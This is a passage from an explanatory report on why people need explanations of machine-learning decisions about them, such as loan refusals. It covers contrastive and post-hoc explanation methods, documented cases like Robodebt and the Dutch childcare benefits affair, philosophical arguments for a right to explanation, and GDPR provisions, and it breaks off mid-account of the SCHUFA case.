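# Why people need explanations of machine learning decisions about them, and where contrastive explanations fall short

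## Which decisions and which models are in question?

A machine learning model is a computer program whose rules come from data. A training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the recorded outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies use such models to judge people, for instance to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to understand, and others are secret. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to give people understandable explanations of how models reach their outputs. One popular form is the contrastive explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the person to get another result. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had had 4,000 euros less debt.

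This report is about consequential decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect on one person, the decision subject. Examples include refusing someone a loan, a job or a benefit, but not recommending a film. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction by treating some uses of AI as high-risk. *Artificial intelligence in the EU financial sector*, a briefing by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, lists credit checks and the pricing of life and health insurance among these uses.

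### From application to refusal

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan of 10,000 euros. Her application becomes a row of features, the recorded facts a model takes as input: an income of 28,000 euros a year, existing debts of 9,000 euros, two late payments in the past year, and three years in her current job. She states her income and job herself. The debts and late payments come from a data supplier, typically a credit bureau that collects repayment records from many lenders.

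A developer has already trained the model on data about past borrowers, including whether they repaid or defaulted. The model uses the applicant's row to compute a score, here an estimated 26% chance that she will default. The lender has set a threshold of 20% and rejects anyone whose estimated risk exceeds it, so it rejects her. The threshold is a commercial choice, and a bank willing to bear more losses could set it at 30% and lend to her.

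One company may fill several of these roles, or several companies may share them. Upstart, an American firm, develops credit models for other lenders. According to the rating agency KBRA, Upstart supplies the online application, the model and the verification process, while its partners make the loans under their own underwriting standards. Upstart (2026) reports that its users include more than 100 banks and credit unions and that over 90% of loans go through with no human intervention on its side. Upstart's *Letter to Shareholders* reports that the company's training data passed 100 million repayment events at the end of 2025, partly because the company matched past applicants to loans they had taken elsewhere. An applicant whom Upstart's model rejected can therefore become a training case for the next version.

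A wrong refusal can start at any of these steps, including data entry. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that requires more than 130 factors. If 1% of entries are wrong, more than half of all forms will contain at least one mistake. (With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%.) An explanation of how the model works would not reveal such a mistake unless it also showed the person being assessed the values entered about them.

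### How common such decisions are

Overall figures for AI use in banking are a poor guide to how many banks use it for credit scoring. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) found that 92% of EU banks deploy AI, but the uses it lists range from credit scoring to drafting meeting minutes. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 of them in 2025, and ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) puts those ten at about 67% of all the large banks that reported this use in production, which implies a total of roughly 15. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) notes that 110 large banks supplied data for 2024, so the share using AI for credit scoring was about one in seven. Singh and colleagues also describe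 a strong increase in this use between 2023 and 2024.

Most of the banks in the workshops built their own credit models. An employee usually made the final decision with the model's support, except on small retail loans, which the banks often automated. "Human in the loop" meant different things at different banks. The ECB observed that at some banks, the human only explained the decision to customers who asked.

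The evidence from outside Europe is patchier. In a worldwide survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of industry respondents were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. In *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reports that examiners found auto lenders using scoring models with more than a thousand input variables. In September 2026, the instalment lender Affirm was using a transformer, a type of neural network also used in chatbots, at US checkouts. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) reports that the model uses the order and timing of events in a person's credit history, whereas a conventional credit score relies on summary measures.

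There is less evidence about hiring, insurance and benefits. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, lists landlords, employers, courts, public agencies and insurers as users of automated decisions, but gives no figures for any of them. Credit is the best documented case, which is one reason so many examples in this field are about loans.

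### Complexity and secrecy

A model is opaque, and often called a black box, when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. According to Rudin, this can be because the model is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or because it is proprietary and its owner will not disclose it.

The distinction between secrecy and complexity matters because they have different remedies. If the owner of a secret ten-line scoring formula publishes it, anyone can work out their own score. But publishing a model that consists of several hundred thousand numbers does almost nothing to help people understand it. They need a simpler model, or a tool that extracts an explanation from the complicated one. COMPAS is secret, whether or not it is also complex. It does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, which judges must weigh separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not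 know this. They could see the omission for themselves if the formula were published.

Secrecy can also prevent the firm that uses a model from understanding it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a third of AI uses in British financial firms came from outside suppliers, up from 17% two years before. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI only partly understood it. If a lender does not know the reasons for a model's decision, it cannot give them to the applicant.

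A model can be as simple as one small decision tree or as complex as hundreds of trees combined. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions ("Are the debts above 8,000 euros?") that ends in a leaf, where the tree gives its output. Each path from the top to a leaf is a rule, and a person can read a tree with eight leaves in a minute. Boosting, a standard technique for tabular data such as loan records, trains hundreds of trees, each to correct the errors left by the trees before it, and adds up their outputs. An ensemble of 500 trees, each six questions deep, holds up to 500 × 64 = 32,000 rules. Each applicant meets the conditions of 500 of these rules, one per tree, with up to 3,000 conditions in total. Reading a few of the rules does not help, because each tree only corrects the combined output of the trees before it and means little alone.

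Neural networks contain parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, rather than rules that can be counted. A modest network with 1,000 inputs and two intermediate layers of 256 and 128 units has about 289,000 parameters. Each unit in the first layer combines all 1,000 inputs, and each unit in the second combines all 256 results. No single weight stands for anything that an applicant would recognise, such as "too much debt".

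Singh and colleagues report that the banks in the European workshops mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring and neural networks for fraud detection. Not all automated refusals come from opaque models, because many lenders still use logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the European Central Bank considers this method transparent enough that the law should generally not treat it as high-risk AI.

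### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

An interpretable model is one whose own workings a person can follow. Rudin holds that no single definition of interpretability fits every field, but that brevity is a useful measure for tabular data because people can keep only about seven items in mind at once. One of Rudin's examples predicts re-arrest with three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes. A model's type doesn't guarantee that it is interpretable. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) point out in *REASONX* that decision trees are readable unless they grow large. Whether interpretable models are less accurate is a separate dispute.

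A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, comes from a separate method applied after training, and it leaves the model as opaque as before. Banks blur this distinction. Most of those in the European workshops said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, yet some could name only the main risk drivers behind an output, not the process that led to it. The ECB found no shared understanding of what explainability means.

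Post-hoc methods also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one case or a small group of similar cases, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. The refused applicant needs a local explanation, and a regulator looking for discrimination needs a more global one. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, argue that local explanations are easier to produce because a model that is very complex overall may behave simply for cases similar to one person's, where perhaps two or three features determine the decision. However, the explanation may not hold for the next applicant.

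Methods also differ in the access they need. Model-specific methods use the model's internals, such as the split points of a tree or the weights of a network. Model-agnostic methods only feed in inputs and record outputs, so they work even when the owner keeps the internals secret, as long as the owner answers queries. One weakness of model-agnostic methods, described by Carrillo and colleagues, is that the explanation depends on a sample of queries, so a different sample can yield a somewhat different explanation of the same decision.

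### Surrogate models and fidelity

Many post-hoc methods rely on a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one, either for all inputs or only for those close to one case. To build one, a developer collects a set of inputs, records the opaque model's output for each, and trains a small decision tree or linear formula to reproduce those outputs. A surrogate for a lending model therefore learns to predict that model's outputs, including its mistakes, rather than whether borrowers repaid. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the opaque model.

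Suppose an opaque model refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants and approves the rest, and a small decision tree agrees with it on 900 of the 1,000. The tree's fidelity is 90%. If 60 of the 100 disagreements are among the refused applicants, the tree approves a fifth of the people the model refused, and any reason taken from the tree would be a reason for the wrong outcome. Fidelity can therefore be lower among the people who most need an explanation than it is overall. Rudin goes further, arguing that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody can tell which, nobody can trust any of them.

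Even a surrogate with high fidelity can misrepresent how a model decides, because two models can agree on outputs and use different features. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear surrogate of COMPAS that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could match the scores by using race even if COMPAS never did. In lending, too, the reasons given may differ from those the model used. The auto lenders that the CFPB examined had not validated that their procedures for picking the reasons in refusal letters gave accurate results.

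### The main families of post-hoc explanation

Feature scores are the most common form of explanation. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced in 2016, creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. This formula is called a local surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation. For example, each extra 1,000 euros of debt might add two percentage points to the estimated risk for applicants similar to this one.

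Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide a prediction among the features. Suppose a model has only two features, income and debts, and its average estimated risk is 10%. The estimate becomes 16% given the applicant's income alone, 14% given her debts alone, and 26% given both. Income adds 6 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes after debts, so its Shapley value is the average, 9. Debts add 4 or 10, so their value is 7, and the two values add up to the whole 16-point gap. With more features, the method averages over every possible combination, filling in the missing values from randomly drawn records. Carrillo and colleagues note that this requires a lot of computation as the number of features grows. Practical versions use a sample of combinations.

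Anchors, from 2018, produces a rule by searching for a short set of conditions under which the output almost never changes, even when the other features do. For example, the model might refuse a loan in 95% of cases where debts exceed 8,000 euros and there are at least two late payments. Such a rule shows which facts are enough for the refusal. Someone who escapes the rule may still be refused, since other rules may also lead to a refusal. In the comparison by State and colleagues, Anchors offers no contrastive output.

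Contrastive explanations compare the actual outcome with an alternative, called the foil, which here is an approval. A search for similar inputs that receive the foil may return a contrastive example, which is one altered record (debts of 5,000 euros and everything else the same), or a contrastive rule, which describes a whole region of such records. A contrastive example shows how much less debt the applicant would have needed to have, which a Shapley value of 7 points for debts does not. The example also avoids part of Rudin's objection to surrogates, because anyone with access to the model can enter the altered record and check whether the result is an approval.

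## Why does a person need the reasons for a decision about them?

If a bank answers questions about an opaque model by citing its accuracy, that figure does not show which people the model misjudged. A model that is right 95% of the time still makes 5,000 errors in 100,000 decisions, and those errors can fall very unevenly. For example, an error rate of 3% among 90,000 people and 23% among the other 10,000 gives the same total (2,700 + 2,300 = 5,000).

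A high accuracy figure is even less reassuring when a model is used to detect something rare. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 benefit claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and its model classifies 95% of both the honest and the fraudulent claims correctly. The model flags 1,900 of the fraudulent claims, but also 4,900 of the 98,000 honest ones, so about 72% of the claims it flags are honest.

Some errors never appear in an institution's own records. A bank finds out that it made a bad loan when the borrower defaults, but if it refuses someone who would have repaid, there is no loan and so no repayment to record. The applicant may be the only person with the knowledge and the motive to spot the mistake, but cannot check the decision without knowing the reasons for it.

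### Five documented cases

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another method, which produced readable rules from the same data, found that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. A hospital that used a model with this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive.

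The researchers decided not to use the network on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and others nobody had noticed. Accuracy tests could not have caught the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care. The readable rule showed the link between asthma and survival, but doctors had to explain why the link existed.

In Houston, the main problem was secrecy. The school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher raised pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores, but SAS kept the formula secret and the district did not verify the scores. The district also told teachers that correcting one person's data would require rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores. The teachers' union sued, and in May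 2017 a federal judge let its due process claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled that October, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify and paying $237,000 in legal fees. With the formula and the data, a teacher could have discovered, for example, that the district had credited her with the wrong pupils, but not whether test results are a fair measure of teaching.

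Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, estimated people's fortnightly income with a program that used no machine learning. The program divided a person's yearly income by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If a casual worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half, when she had no work, the program would assign her A$1,000 a fortnight all year and could then bill her for benefits she was entitled to. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation, on top of an earlier settlement.

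Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, notes that publicity about the averaging method helped people correct mistaken debts, even without an explanation of their own cases. But they still needed their old payslips to find out what they had earned in each fortnight.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved both an opaque model and a harsh rule. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning risk model to select benefit claims for closer checks, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The officials who handled the selected claims could not see why the model had picked them. Between 2005 and 2019, the authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and that December the data protection authority fined the tax authority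 2.75 million euros. An explanation of the risk scores could have revealed the role of nationality, but it would not have helped parents who had to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small error in their paperwork, because that rule came from the authority's strict reading of benefits law.

In a current American hiring case, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use screening software from the firm Workday and that the software discriminated against him. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied, in the middle of the night. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, without deciding whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does. According to an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (2026), a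 2026 ruling in the case narrowed pre-trial access to Workday's own bias-testing data. Reasons for each rejection might show that a filter had relied on a graduation date, which reveals an applicant's age, but showing whether older applicants did worse as a group would require statistics on many applicants.

### Four purposes of an explanation

People ask for explanations for at least four purposes, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another. Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish three of these purposes in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*: justifying the use of a model, recourse and contestation. A fourth is to find errors or discrimination that affect many people.

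**Justifying the use of a model** concerns everyone the model is used to assess. The institution has to show that the model is reliable and uses legitimate considerations. Huang and Grote place this burden on developers and institutions, since ordinary people cannot test a model's reliability. Explaining how the model works may not be enough. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of an applicant refused a mortgage because of a short loan history. The lender might use loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or merely because it correlates with wealth. Taylor considers the second reason less fair, and an applicant who knows only that loan history mattered cannot tell which one applies.

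British school grades in 2020 are a similar case. Britain cancelled exams because of the pandemic, and the replacement formula took each school's expected performance into account, which lowered grades at underperforming schools. A student could understand this fully and still object that other people's results should not determine hers.

A government also has a democratic reason to justify its models in public. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, according to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a summary by his research group, MINT. Privacy International makes similar practical demands of companies in *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026), calling for public registers of the algorithms used to manage workers, with each algorithm's purpose, the importance of its inputs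 and the source of its data.

A refused loan applicant who wants **recourse** accepts that the bank judged her correctly and wants to know what to change before she applies again, such as her debts. In **contestation**, the applicant believes the refusal was wrong and wants the bank to revoke it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes the two by the fact the model tries to predict, which here is whether she would repay. In recourse, she assumes that she would have defaulted, and she tries to change both that fact and the decision. In contestation, she maintains that she would have repaid and tries to bring the decision into line with that fact.

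Huang and Grote describe the applicant's relationship with the bank as cooperative when she seeks recourse and adversarial when she contests the decision. To contest a decision, she has to find the error, and the bank may prefer that she doesn't, because an error can bring liability and a loss of trust. She may need less evidence to trigger a review than to overturn the decision outright, and Huang and Grote adopt the less demanding standard.

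An applicant may not know whether she needs to correct an error in her record or change her circumstances. Suppose the credit bureau has mixed up her file with a stranger's, and the two late payments on her record are his. Advice to pay on time would be useless to her, since she already does. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) proposes a notice listing the values that would have led to approval and telling her whom to contact if her true record already matches them. If it does not, the notice would give her a deadline for making the changes and trying again.

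**Finding errors and discrimination** is mainly work for developers, auditors and regulators, who look for patterns across many cases. Krishnan (2020), whose argument Buijsman (2026) summarises in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, points out that auditors can detect bias by comparing outcomes between groups, without knowing how the model works. This would suit the Workday case, but it would have failed with the pneumonia model. Asthma patients in the records did have a low death rate, so the model's predictions for them matched the data. Only someone who saw that the model treated asthma as a protective factor would have known that something was wrong.

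### The argument from informed self-advocacy

Kate Vredenburgh makes the most influential moral case for a right to explanation. She starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's general account of rights, in which rights limit what individuals and institutions may do at their own discretion. To justify such a limit, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest against a real threat, that nothing else protects the interest as well, and that the burden is tolerable for everyone.

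The interest is *informed self-advocacy*, a set of abilities that people use to look after themselves within an institution. They can tell decision-makers what matters to them so that the rules take it into account, adapt to existing rules (for instance, by getting the qualifications for a job), and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities support each other. For example, training for years for a profession makes little sense if an error that nobody will correct could keep you out of it.

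Vredenburgh argues that this interest is especially strong in institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people have authority over others and know things that the others do not. An institution is non-voluntary if people cannot reasonably avoid it, either because it can coerce them or because it distributes goods they can hardly do without. When people cannot leave, the institution's power over them is legitimate only if they can follow its rules and correct its mistakes. In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest and finally execute Josef K. without telling him the charge, so he can neither obey the law nor prove his innocence.

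Opaque models and opaque bureaucracies both threaten this interest. Vredenburgh's main example is IMPACT, which Washington, D.C. introduced to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs.

People need explanations, not just evidence that something went wrong. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. Each application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal agency responsible. Vredenburgh asks what would have happened if Behm's father had not been a lawyer. Most people would need the reasons for using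 the test to make sense of a "red" score, because they do not know what the employer takes it to measure or whether it measures that well.

Vredenburgh concludes that institutions owe people two types of explanation. A *normative* explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, and people need it to influence the rules or challenge a decision. A *causal* explanation states the rule and what people can generally do to satisfy it. For example, a bank would tell the refused applicant that it rejects anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 20% and that debts and late payments count heavily in the estimate. It would also explain why it considers debts and late payments relevant, and what tends to help people repay.

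Vredenburgh's causal explanations describe what leads people to repay loans. A contrastive explanation instead identifies which inputs would have changed the model's output, so an applicant who follows one might improve her score without becoming any more likely to repay.

Vredenburgh does not ask institutions to trace every computation or tailor explanations to each person. High-level descriptions of the rules are usually enough, and experts should help people use them free of charge. The requirements vary with what is at stake. If a decision can impose serious harm or deny an entitlement, the right to an explanation rules out procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to comply. Explanations can be more abstract for decisions that distribute benefits, provided everyone is equally well placed to compete. Vredenburgh also accepts that explanations achieve little on their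 own. Someone who learns why an agency refused her benefits cannot overturn the refusal without an appeals process.

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) dispute that self-advocacy can support a general right to an explanation. They argue that an explanation must be reliable and open to independent checks to be useful for self-advocacy, and that these requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go along. For example, a panel choosing a theatre director might choose worse if it could rely only on criteria that an outsider can verify. Cordasco and Véliz therefore base any duty to give full explanations on legality, fairness and trust.

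The objection narrows Vredenburgh's conclusion more than it refutes it. Many consequential decisions are less open-ended than the choice of a director. A benefits agency applies criteria written by legislators, so requiring it to give verifiable reasons should reduce its accuracy only slightly. Credit is a harder case. The bank has a clear goal, repayment, but an opaque model may predict it in ways nobody would have thought of. How much accuracy a lender would lose by giving up those ways of predicting repayment is an empirical question.

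### The argument from planning

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano start from what people need to plan their lives. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. If a bank refuses the loan, the rest of the plan fails too. To show how far the effects of one decision can spread, they cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those could not find another. People who cannot expect to overcome such setbacks have little reason to make long-term plans.

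One successful appeal or reapplication does not give a person this security. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a *robust* good, which reliably provides some other benefit across a range of possible situations. Friendship is an example, because a friend favours you now and would still do so if your luck changed. Recourse is robust in the same way. People who have it can get unfavourable decisions reversed, and they know that they could do so again if something else went wrong. It therefore benefits even people whom no bank has ever refused, since they can plan with less fear. (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano use "recourse" broadly, so that it includes appeals against mistaken decisions.)

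They also offer a version of their argument that rests on Kant's ethics instead of on benefits. Kantians base human dignity on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life. An institution that hides what it would take to get a different result makes this capacity harder to exercise.

The planning argument requires less explanation than Vredenburgh's in one respect. To plan, an applicant needs to know what would get her the loan, but not how the bank justifies its rules, so a good contrastive explanation might be enough.

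In another respect it requires more, because the institution has to stand by what it says. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who learns the minimum grade average for a computer science course and spends a year retaking classes to reach it. By then, the university has raised the minimum. The explanation was true when she received it, but planning around it did not help her. Sometimes the institution has no reasonable change to recommend. If a would-be pilot's eyesight is too poor and risky surgery is the only remedy, advice to have the surgery may just make him blame himself for refusing.

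### Are human decision-makers any less opaque?

Critics of a right to explanation often point out that human decisions are opaque too. Recruiters seldom tell candidates how they chose between them, and a loan officer may sincerely cite an applicant's income when the applicant's accent influenced the decision. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that much human decision-making has serious transparency problems, and they worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects this argument, which he restates as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that it should be more transparent.

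Even if the first premise is true, the second does not follow, because people may have a legitimate complaint against both human and machine decision-makers. Vredenburgh's argument applies to any non-voluntary hierarchy, whether or not it uses a computer, and Josef K. is a victim of human officials. Where human decisions matter most, the law already requires an explanation. British employment law, for instance, requires employers to give reasons for a dismissal if asked.

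The reasons people give can also be useful even when they don't perfectly describe what those people were thinking. If a manager says she dismissed an employee for lateness, he can produce his timesheets or point to colleagues who were late more often. He can't respond this way to an unexplained score. A flaw in widely used software can also affect the same person at every company that uses it, whereas one prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants at only one company.

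It would be unreasonable to require a complete account of a model's computations, when no loan officer could describe the activity of his neurons and nobody expects him to.

### Can institutions meet the demand?

Taylor raises three difficulties for a right to explanation. First, it may be impossible to extract from a very complex model the facts that made a difference to its decision. Second, even if it is possible, some purposes call for reasons, and a model has none. Taylor compares asking a model for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. Third, this right would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers ever faced, and require an overhaul of banking, medicine, policing and much else.

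The first difficulty depends on the type of explanation. Anyone who can query a model can change one input and see whether the output changes, however complex the model is. Finding out *why* the change matters is much harder. Even if the model has no reasons, the bank had reasons for choosing the data, the outcome to predict and the 20% threshold, and it can defend or abandon these choices. Taylor acknowledges that a model may reflect the reasons of the institution that uses it, but observes that institutions often hide those reasons too. That is an argument for making institutions disclose them.

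The burden is a more serious problem. Vredenburgh answers that many legal systems already require reasons from administrators, employers and lenders, so the burden must be tolerable. High-level rules are also easier to provide than full explanations. A developer can extract them from an opaque model by training a simpler surrogate, while the institution keeps using the opaque model to decide. But wherever the surrogate's output differs from the model's, people receive reasons for a decision that the model did not make. Vredenburgh concedes that some processes allow only very abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations, and would prohibit opaque procedures in some high-stakes cases. Some campaigners welcome such a prohibition, at least for governments. EFF holds that public systems behind consequential decisions must be interpretable, explainable and auditable, and that many of the most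 popular AI architectures are not.

Taylor would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, whether or not anyone can explain how it does so. This approach suits regulators and works even when a company keeps its model secret, but it offers much less to an individual. A regulator could find that a lending model has an acceptable error rate in every group and still be unable to tell a wrongly refused applicant that she is one of the errors. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy.

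In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation. They argue that in most other cases an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from it.

Robodebt partly supports their view. Hundreds of thousands of people had the same problem, and publicity about a single formula could help all of them. But in Houston, a teacher needed to see the data behind her own score. If the district had linked her to the wrong pupils, neither a general description of the formula nor statistics for the whole district would have revealed the error. Nobody knows how common such errors are, partly because the people best placed to find them seldom see their data.

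### Can laypeople use an explanation?

Grote and Paulo (2025), as Huang and Grote summarise them, argue that interpreting an explanation of a model correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field. Most decision subjects lack one or the other. A refused applicant may read that her debts added seven percentage points to her estimated risk and not know whether seven is a lot, what it is being compared with, or whether paying off half the debt would remove half the points. If only experts can interpret such explanations, a right to them would mostly benefit people who can afford to hire an expert.

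The objection is stronger for some explanations than for others. A person can see without any statistics that a late payment belongs to someone else, or that a program has spread half a year's wages over the whole year, but they would need to know a good deal of statistics to judge whether a personality test validly measures reliability at work.

For the harder cases, Vredenburgh proposes free experts and advocates, modeled on caseworkers in welfare offices. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, people received refusals that gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason. Vi Simpson, a state senator, pointed out that in the past they could have called their caseworker to ask which document or signature was missing. After the automation, they had nobody to call who could interpret the reason, so it was useless to them.

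An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could. If dozens of people with the same diagnosis reported "red" scores to one adviser, the adviser would have far better grounds for a complaint than Behm's father had. Trade unions could do this for workers, and Privacy International considers collective bargaining important for correcting the imbalance of information. Such help costs money, though, and an institution that automated its decisions to save on staff has little incentive to pay for it. Without that help, the objection still applies to any explanation that an ordinary person cannot interpret alone.

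### Is tested reliability enough?

Alex London (2019) uses medicine to argue that reliability can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and rightly, because it relieved pain. Where knowledge of causes is poor, London thinks it is wrong to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one, because the less accurate system will miss diseases and send people for unnecessary tests. As Buijsman recounts, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a similar position with a stricter notion of reliability. They require that a system do well in tests and that experts have grounds to regard its output as a sound basis for the decision. A program that predicts criminality from faces would fail this standard even if it tested well.

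London's argument is persuasive for many diagnoses, but drugs are tested for effectiveness differently from how models are tested for accuracy. In a randomised trial, some patients receive the drug and others do not, so researchers can see what the drug does. An accuracy test compares a model's predictions with past records, so it does not show what will happen once people act on the predictions. The pneumonia network did well in accuracy tests, yet hospitals that relied on it might have sent asthma patients home to die. Hospitals could run trials of models too, and a careful trial might have uncovered the danger, but only after putting some patients at risk.

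Medicine is also unusual because doctor and patient normally want the same thing, and the patient can refuse the treatment. A bank sets its threshold to protect its own profits, and the applicant has no say. Evidence that the model is reliable on average justifies the bank's confidence in it but gives the applicant no way to show that she is an exception.

Buijsman has a different objection to the reliability argument. In many high-stakes settings, a person makes the final decision with a model's help, and an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions. Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The control group, without AI, was right in 55.5% of cases. Participants who saw the output of a system with 86% accuracy were right in only 53.9%, mainly because they kept their own answer in 72% of the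 cases where they disagreed with the system. Professional recruiters instead relied too much on AI in a study by Dell'Acqua (2022), where 181 recruiters each assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, because they put in less effort.

These results cast doubt on the assumption that a better model automatically leads to better outcomes. They do not show that explanations would solve the problem, and Buijsman acknowledges that current methods of explaining AI typically fail to do so. The argument also does not apply to fully automated decisions, such as those on many small retail loans, where no person reviews the model's decision.

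Buijsman proposes requiring an explanation of the decision, but not necessarily of the model. Decision-makers should decide for reasons they can state themselves, and they may use opaque AI for support as long as they do more than check its outputs. A bank would not meet this requirement if its model made the decision and an employee only explained the result to customers who asked.

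## What does the law entitle a person to be told?

In the European Union, a refused loan applicant's rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its strongest protections cover only decisions made without human involvement. Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they used a computer.

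### How the GDPR's provisions fit together

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A controller (an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

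Article 22 does not mention explanations. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, refers to a right to obtain one, but recitals only help courts interpret the binding articles. The closest binding text is Article 15(1)(h), which lets a person ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and for its significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to give the same information without being asked, around the time they obtain the data, which is usually before any decision has been made. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that scholars disagreed over whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed.

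Article 15(1)(h) refers back to Article 22, so to be sure of an answer, the applicant has to show that the decision was automated. She can then ask about its logic and use what she learns to contest the refusal. A bank could try to stop her at the start by replying that another company had calculated her score, and that company could reply that it had not refused her application.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

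A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the authority to court.

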